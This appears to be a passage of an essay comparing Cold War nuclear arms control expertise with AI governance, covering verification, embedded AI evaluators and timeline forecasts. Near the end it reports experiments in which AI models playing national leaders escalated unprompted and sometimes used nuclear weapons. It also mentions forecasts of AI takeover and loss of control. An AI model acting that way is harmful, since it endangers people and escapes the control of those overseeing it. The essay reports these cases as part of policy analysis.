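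Interests explain why both governments wanted an agreement better than they explain its terms. Some terms clearly came from bargaining. Maurer describes a late Pentagon proposal that would have let the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected it because they believed the Soviets would accept only equal limits. But bargaining does not explain why the administration already had a detailed plan for low limits, which officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the State Department had prepared because they believed missile defenses were dangerous.

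Monitoring is another possible explanation for the agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that each side needs to see enough to be sure the other is complying, but that showing too much can make a country less secure. Khrushchev, for example, feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. Satellites eased this problem in SALT. On this view, the engineers who built the satellites may have done more for arms control than the strategists, though someone still had to design limits that satellites could check.

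Changes in domestic politics may also affect whether states reach agreements. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty about a rival's politics, for example after a change of leader, can make agreements possible. The American cases are mixed. Kennedy's election brought arms control experts into office, while Nixon's added months to the delay in the SALT talks that began with the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

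### Preparation and results

If expertise were the main thing missing, the best-prepared proposals should have done best.

| Proposal | Expert preparation | Main obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | About three months | The Soviet Union wanted its own bomb | Failed |
| Complete test ban, 1958–1963 | Five years of talks and research | Inspections, and American support for further testing | Failed |
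| Partial test ban, 1963 | Same five years, spent mostly on the tests it left out | Khrushchev wanted a complete ban until mid-1963 | Signed |
| Hotline, 1963 | A few letters, memos and draft proposals | Few after the Cuban missile crisis | Signed within eight months of the crisis |
| Limits on missile defense, 1964–1972 | Eight years of argument and drafting | Soviet doubts, then a dispute over the number of sites | Signed |
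| MIRV ban, 1967–1972 | Warnings from early 1967, detailed plans by 1969 | The United States was ahead and wanted to stay there | Failed |

Whether a powerful group expected to lose something predicts a proposal's success better than the amount of scientific work behind it. The complete test ban had the most such work and failed, while the hotline needed very little and succeeded. However, it is easy to call the opposition strong once a proposal has failed. In early 1967, limits on missile defense looked hopeless in both capitals. But the Senate's tied vote on Safeguard in August 1969 was a visible sign that American support for missile defense was weakening, nearly three years before the ABM Treaty.

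The 1946 plan shows that a government can assemble experts quickly when trained people already exist. Its consultants worked fast because J. Robert Oppenheimer and his fellow physicists had spent the war learning how to make a bomb. After the plan failed, nearly a decade passed before the next serious effort at arms control, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009). The United States had plenty of nuclear physicists throughout, so a shortage of experts cannot explain the gap.

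The complete test ban is even stronger evidence that technical knowledge was not enough. Seismologists solved the monitoring problem in the late 1960s, but governments took almost 30 more years to finish a treaty, so the science was probably not the main obstacle. According to James Goodby's Hoover Institution history, Moscow also resisted exempting underground tests partly because it thought the United States and Britain would be better at them, a concern that seismologists could not remove.

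### The problem with studying only successes

Historians of arms control often start with a treaty and look back for the people who thought of it. They would find experts this way even if the experts had no effect. Suppose governments consider 100 proposals to limit weapons, experts work on 80 of them, and each proposal has a 10 percent chance of success with or without experts. About ten proposals will become agreements, and experts will have worked on about eight of those. A historian who studied only the ten agreements might conclude that experts caused most of them. Comparing all 100 proposals would show the same success rate with experts (8 of 80) as without them (2 of 20).

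Few Cold War cases belong in the second group. By 1958 both superpowers had scientists or officers working on almost every nuclear question, so historians cannot easily find a proposal that no expert had studied. The hotline comes closest, and its success suggests that governments could manage a simple agreement without years of specialist work, though it offers little guidance about complicated agreements.

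Later cases suggest that the experts were less powerful. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines how a network of scientists and strategists supported joint nuclear programs between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Many of those programs eventually faltered. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how governments more recently abandoned several arms control treaties, and how Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty's transparency measures in 2023. Expert communities evidently cannot preserve an agreement after leaders turn against it. We do not know whether these programs and treaties would have ended sooner without the experts.

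War on the Rocks reports that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. This wider set of cases also counts against the simplest argument from power, that rivals sign agreements only when relations are already improving. Whether the agreements were successes is also open to dispute. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* calls SALT I a milestone for détente but also says it spurred the arms race.

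### What would probably have happened without the experts

The partial test ban would probably have come at about the same time without the Cambridge meetings. The leaders wanted it because of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis and worry about West Germany, and the idea of exempting underground tests was older than the meetings. The treaty depended on scientists who could detect explosions in the air and under water, but governments needed them for intelligence work anyway.

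The ABM Treaty is the agreement that the experts are most likely to have changed. Without the experts, Congress might still have refused to pay for most of Safeguard, given its cost and the unpopularity of the Vietnam War. The United States could then have ended up with a small missile defense and no treaty. The American position came from what Maurer calls a "creative misunderstanding" between Pentagon leaders, who wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same low level of missile defense, and officials who thought missile defenses were dangerous. Someone could have drafted a treaty later, but Nixon wanted one before the 1972 election, and preparing one from scratch might have taken too long.

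An earlier start would probably not have brought SALT forward by much. If the Cambridge group had met in 1955, it could have had a theory ready before Sputnik, but the Soviet Union would still have been far behind in missiles in the mid-1960s and unwilling to freeze its forces at that level. More experts would not have produced a MIRV ban either, since Nixon already had several good plans for one and did not want it.

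Earlier research on earthquakes might have made more difference. If the government had funded it in the early 1950s, American negotiators might have had accurate earthquake counts by 1959. Opponents of a complete test ban would then have had to argue openly for more testing instead of claiming that nobody could detect cheating.

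## What the precedent suggests for AI governance expertise

The negotiators would have had better earthquake data in 1959 only if someone had funded seismology years earlier. Many writers on AI draw a broader lesson from the Cold War, which is that people should learn how to govern AI before governments ask for their help. The history supports this advice much better for some kinds of work than for others, and recent forecasts of AI progress suggest there may be too little time to follow all of it.

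### How writers on AI have used the history

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. Two were hopeful: norms against a weapon can slow its spread, and organized communities of experts can help bring about arms control. But Maas also argued that complex systems will always have some accidents, so a promise to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" gives little assurance.

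In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) asked whether AI researchers were a community like the one behind the ABM Treaty, and reported doubts that those concerned with military AI agreed on enough to count as one. They had not won an international ban or stopped military research, but they had disrupted the US military's relations with technology companies, especially Google. That disruption did not last, and Fujimoto and Benz describe several newer partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies.

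Zaidi and Dafoe used the Baruch Plan to study when governments take radical ideas seriously. In passages reprinted by BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they say that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis both help. They add that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, while a future technology may come without such a warning. AI experts might therefore have to persuade governments without a disaster to point to, or offer a plan within a few weeks of one.

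The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Beijing could also be suspicious of an AI plan that only American experts had worked on, as Moscow was of the Baruch Plan.

More recent work is less concerned with whether the two technologies are alike. Hatz found that the nuclear comparison can supply useful concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and that none of these uses requires a close match. The case for training experts early does need a fairly close match, however, because it rests on four claims:

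1. Useful expertise takes years to build.
2. It has to exist before governments want it.
3. It improves governments' decisions.
4. AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for the first three claims to apply.

### How long people and methods take

In the Cold War, an able newcomer with good colleagues could do important work within one to three years. Newcomers to AI governance should be able to do so at least as quickly, since thousands of people already understand the technology. Far fewer also understand weapons, intelligence or diplomacy. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that some AI companies have begun hiring people to think about security, but that "the pool of qualified talent is shallow" and competition for such people is intense.

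Some programs are trying to train more arms control experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Negotiating Stability* describes a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, in which 20 early- and mid-career people learn from senior arms control experts. If the fellowship took 20 new people every year, it would need ten years to train 200, about as many researchers as RAND had in 1948.

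Developing methods that rival governments both accept can take much longer than training individual experts. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban. Diplomats later used its work in the 1996 treaty. Daley argues that an AI equivalent could not take that long and should work in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The claim that expertise takes years is therefore much stronger for shared, tested methods than for individual people.

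### Whether the work has to come first

Baker (2023) makes the best argument for preparing early, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker considers rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialized chips. An agreement might, for example, require a developer to stop training a model once it reached a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Mechanisms built into the chips would help show how they had been used, and inspectors would check that nobody had removed or altered these mechanisms.

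Baker then compares the likely objections with ones that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Countries might not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but by Baker's rough estimate they would cost no more than nuclear inspections, as long as the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centers.

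This optimism depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

Nuclear inspections expanded in stages. Inspectors under the nonproliferation system began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, but some earlier systems failed badly. One focused on facilities that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments strengthened the system afterward, but AI negotiators may not get a second chance if the first failure is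 serious enough.

Early preparation matters less for simple measures such as the hotline. Baker's argument applies to agreements that depend on equipment and inspection routines, which officials cannot improvise in a crisis.

For now, AI experts are mostly working ahead of government demand. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a later book by Maas, says most new international norms on AI are not binding, and that disputes over definitions have delayed progress on autonomous weapons. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a final document.

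Demand for verification may not arrive just because the methods are ready. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification depends on mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this political condition has disappeared since the end of the Cold War. The claim about trust seems too strong, since the SALT negotiators did not trust each other and relied on satellites instead. But inspections inside another country's data centers would require more trust than SALT did.

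### What experts can improve

The Cold War experts were most useful when they had to define something technical, such as which radars the ABM Treaty would allow. AI agreements will need similar help. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that existing frameworks do not distinguish weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous weapons. It proposes a definition based on how the weapons behave and recommends involving AI researchers at every stage of regulation.

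The nuclear strategists' political judgment was less reliable, as the missile gap and Vietnam showed. AI experts have the added problem that they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The strategists argued over missile defense and targeting, but they all accepted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city.

The experts also work in separate groups. Shaw and colleagues describe a gap between people who worry that AI could cause human extinction and people who worry that it could help a terrorist build a weapon. Shaw and colleagues think much of the practical work lies between these concerns, for example on how AI might change the way a government interprets an attack warning. A government that consulted only one group could easily miss that work.

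Money is another reason for caution. RAND depended on the Air Force for funding, and many AI experts depend on the companies that an agreement would restrain. A researcher who owns shares in one of these companies could lose a great deal if governments slowed its work. Financial interests could also bias experts in favor of restrictions, since an established company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and a safety organization may raise more money when people are frightened.

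Governments therefore need advisers whose income does not depend on what they advise. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls expert communities vital for AI policy, as they were for nuclear safeguards. The Cold War record supports this view for safeguards and definitions, but it gives much less reason to defer to experts on how a rival will behave or how much risk to accept.

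### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and decided which civilians could learn about them. Private industry, by contrast, does most AI development, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes. Laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would therefore have to carry out much of any agreement, and each has its own secrets to protect. But civilians already know how AI works. A Chinese or American diplomat who wants to understand a large AI model can ask a professor, while Soviet diplomats could not even find out the names of their own country's missiles. This advantage would shrink if governments began to classify the most important research.

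**Speed.** SALT I could freeze missile launchers for five years because a launcher in 1977 was still recognizably the same kind of object as one in 1972. Limits on AI may go out of date much sooner. Suppose an agreement covers training runs above a certain amount of computing, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at the limit with one twenty-seventh of the computing. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing when they answer questions. Experts would have to keep revising such an agreement after governments signed it.

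**Verification.** A large data center is easy to find because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling, but the same building may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how a company organizes its most valuable work, or how quickly a country could put its chips to military use. Daley describes how this could become a vicious circle:

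1. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see.
2. The inspectors are then less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks reveal more secrets, so the fear of spying grows.

Better AI could make the circle worse, because a system that is good at spotting violations is also good at inferring secrets from the same data. So Daley wants monitoring equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what information left the building. It is still uncertain whether this would work against a government's intelligence service. Baker is more hopeful, but both want engineers to develop and test the equipment before negotiators depend on it.

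Rivals' interest in an AI agreement may depend on how long a lead would last. The ABM Treaty made sense partly because neither side could stop the other from destroying it. If a lead in AI would soon be overtaken, rivals might each want warning of what the other is training, but if it could become a permanent monopoly, the country in front would have little reason to agree to anything. The United States saw little reason to limit MIRVs while it was ahead, although its lead lasted only a few years.

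The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China favors AI arms control because it is behind in important areas and intends to ignore the rules, as the institute says the Soviet Union did. The possibility of cheating is a good reason not to sign an agreement that nobody can check, and also a reason to work on verification. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation.

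AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for the Cold War precedent to show how inspections and expert advice work. The Cold War agreements also needed a shared interest in restraint, and the resemblance does not show that the United States and China have one.

### Today's institutions and their Cold War counterparts

The closest thing to PSAC and JASON may be the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its own employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

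These terms are better than JASON's, whose sponsors decide whether anyone else can read its reports. Working with more than one company also gives METR some protection, much as a second client saved JASON in 2019. But the evaluators get their access from the companies they are evaluating, whereas PSAC got its access from the president, who could order a reluctant agency to cooperate.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out plans to assess the industry-wide risk of losing control of AI and to measure how far AI could automate AI research. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR concluded that faster growth in computing could not explain the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but the public version left out the evidence. Outsiders had a similar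 problem in 1959 with the Air Force's earthquake counts, which turned out to be badly wrong. METR's conclusion may well be right, but a second team with the same access should check it.

Government AI institutes, like the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, have their own technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute began as a taskforce that received £100 million from the government in 2023. The American agency started on a roughly similar scale, since its first $10 million would be worth about $100 million in 2023 dollars. The British institute tests models, however, and does not negotiate treaties.

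RAND now studies AI. One of its 2025 reports, cited by Shaw and colleagues, examines how criminals or terrorists might use automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet. RAND's early strategists could spend years on one client's problems, using that client's secret data. An AI researcher at a think tank can publish more freely but usually cannot examine a company's unreleased models.

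The organizers of several meetings are trying to do what Pugwash and the Cambridge seminar did. Shaw and colleagues name Pugwash as an inspiration for their Asilomar process, which began in California in April 2026 with more than 100 people from companies, universities and governments. Its organizers plan a second meeting for April 2027. The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, draws a few hundred researchers, executives, activists, funders and politicians. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), one of the conference's organizers remarks that no single person can make sense of AI developments any longer.

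The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, as the Doty group did with Americans and Soviets. China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and research institutes. The Chinese scientists involved know far more about AI than Georgy Arbatov's institute could know about Soviet missiles. It is less clear whether they can influence Chinese leaders, which was also the hardest thing to establish about the Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

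| Cold War body | Closest AI counterpart | Known size or funding | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC and JASON | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Six METR staff at Anthropic; four organizations at OpenAI | Companies grant the access |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million to start | Tests models instead of negotiating |
| Pugwash | Asilomar process | More than 100 people at the first meeting | Companies take part |
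| Cambridge seminar | The Curve | A few hundred people a year | Much broader, with less time for detailed work |
| RAND as a training ground | Fellowship for future arms control experts | 20 fellows | Fellows do not spend years on one problem |

AI governance already has more people and meetings than arms control had in 1958, but small groups in the field have less time to work on one question until they have an answer. RAND and the 1960 summer study were productive because they had that time.

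### Forecasts and lead times

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

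METR's study of Anthropic was their most important evidence. METR combined the results of many tests into one score and estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the total pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, according to 凤凰网.

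The group has changed its forecasts quickly. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change. By November, they believed AI was speeding up progress to a degree that even their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4 percent chance. Carrying out a plan to train experts takes longer than these forecasts have lasted.

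Other forecasters expect either more or less time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Narayanan thinks AI will spread like a normal technology unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

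These forecasts concern different events, but each can serve as a rough deadline.

| Forecast | Time from December 2026 | Cold War work that took about as long | What could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | 1 to 13 months | The 1946 control plan (3 months); the hotline after the Cuban crisis (10 months) | Emergency contacts, and draft agreements by people who already know the subject |
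| Superintelligence by 2030 | 3 to 4 years | The bomber-basing study; the theory of arms control (about 3 years each) | Newly trained experts, tested ways to monitor large data centers, and perhaps a first limited agreement |
| Full automation around 2040 | About 13 years | From the 1958 conferences to SALT I (14 years) | Experienced negotiators, and an inspection system that governments have revised several times |

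If the 2027 forecast is right, a student who starts a doctorate now will finish too late to help with the first decisions. Governments would have to assign people who already understand AI to work with people who understand treaties. However, Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the pause would give experts more time. Someone would still need to work out beforehand what companies should do during the pause and how others could check that they were doing it.

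Cold War arms control experts did most of their work after the weapons existed. The test-ban treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima, and SALT I 27 years after. Governments could go on learning because deterrence held, or because they were lucky. They might not have that time after advanced AI is built if it is as hard to control as Christiano fears, though they would have plenty of time to correct mistakes if Narayanan is right.

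People with different forecasts should choose different projects. Suppose one project takes two years and another takes ten, and they are worth 1 and 3 respectively if they are ready before AI surpasses every human expert. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that this will happen before 2029, which leaves an 80 percent chance of having at least two years. For someone who shares that view and sees a 55 percent chance of having ten years, the long project is worth more on average, at 1.65 compared with 0.8. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50 percent. For someone who sees a 45 percent chance of having two years and a 10 percent chance of having ten, the short project is worth more, at 0.45 compared with 0.3.

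The example's ten-year chances and values are invented, but it shows why a median date is not enough for planning. Even someone who expects full automation in 2040 has a reason to finish some quick work now, and someone who expects it much sooner may still want a few people on long projects in case the forecast is wrong.

### Whether AI could speed up the preparation

AI could also help the experts. It can already do a good deal of research and programming, so it might design monitoring software, compare draft treaties and look for ways parties could cheat on them far faster than a Cold War team could. How much it helps would depend on how much of the experts' work is research.

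Suppose preparing an agreement normally takes ten years: four for research, three for testing equipment in real data centers, and three for persuading officials and negotiating. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and the testing one and a half times as fast, the total falls to 0.4 + 2 + 3 = 5.4 years. But if AI progress continues at 1.7 times its old pace, AI will advance as far in those 5.4 years as it once did in about nine. The experts would finish much sooner but be only slightly better prepared for the AI that existed by then.

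Persuasion and negotiation would take up more than half of the shortened schedule, much as they did before the ABM Treaty. Starting talks between American and Chinese experts early may therefore save more time than adding researchers, because AI can do less to speed up talks than research.

Fujimoto and Benz go further and suggest studying whether AI models could join international expert communities and help rivals manage conflicting aims. They also describe experiments in which earlier models, playing national leaders in simulated crises, escalated without being told to and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave better, but Chinese and American negotiators would still have little reason to accept advice from an AI made by a company in the other country. The two governments would need a way to test an AI together before they could use it to settle a dispute.
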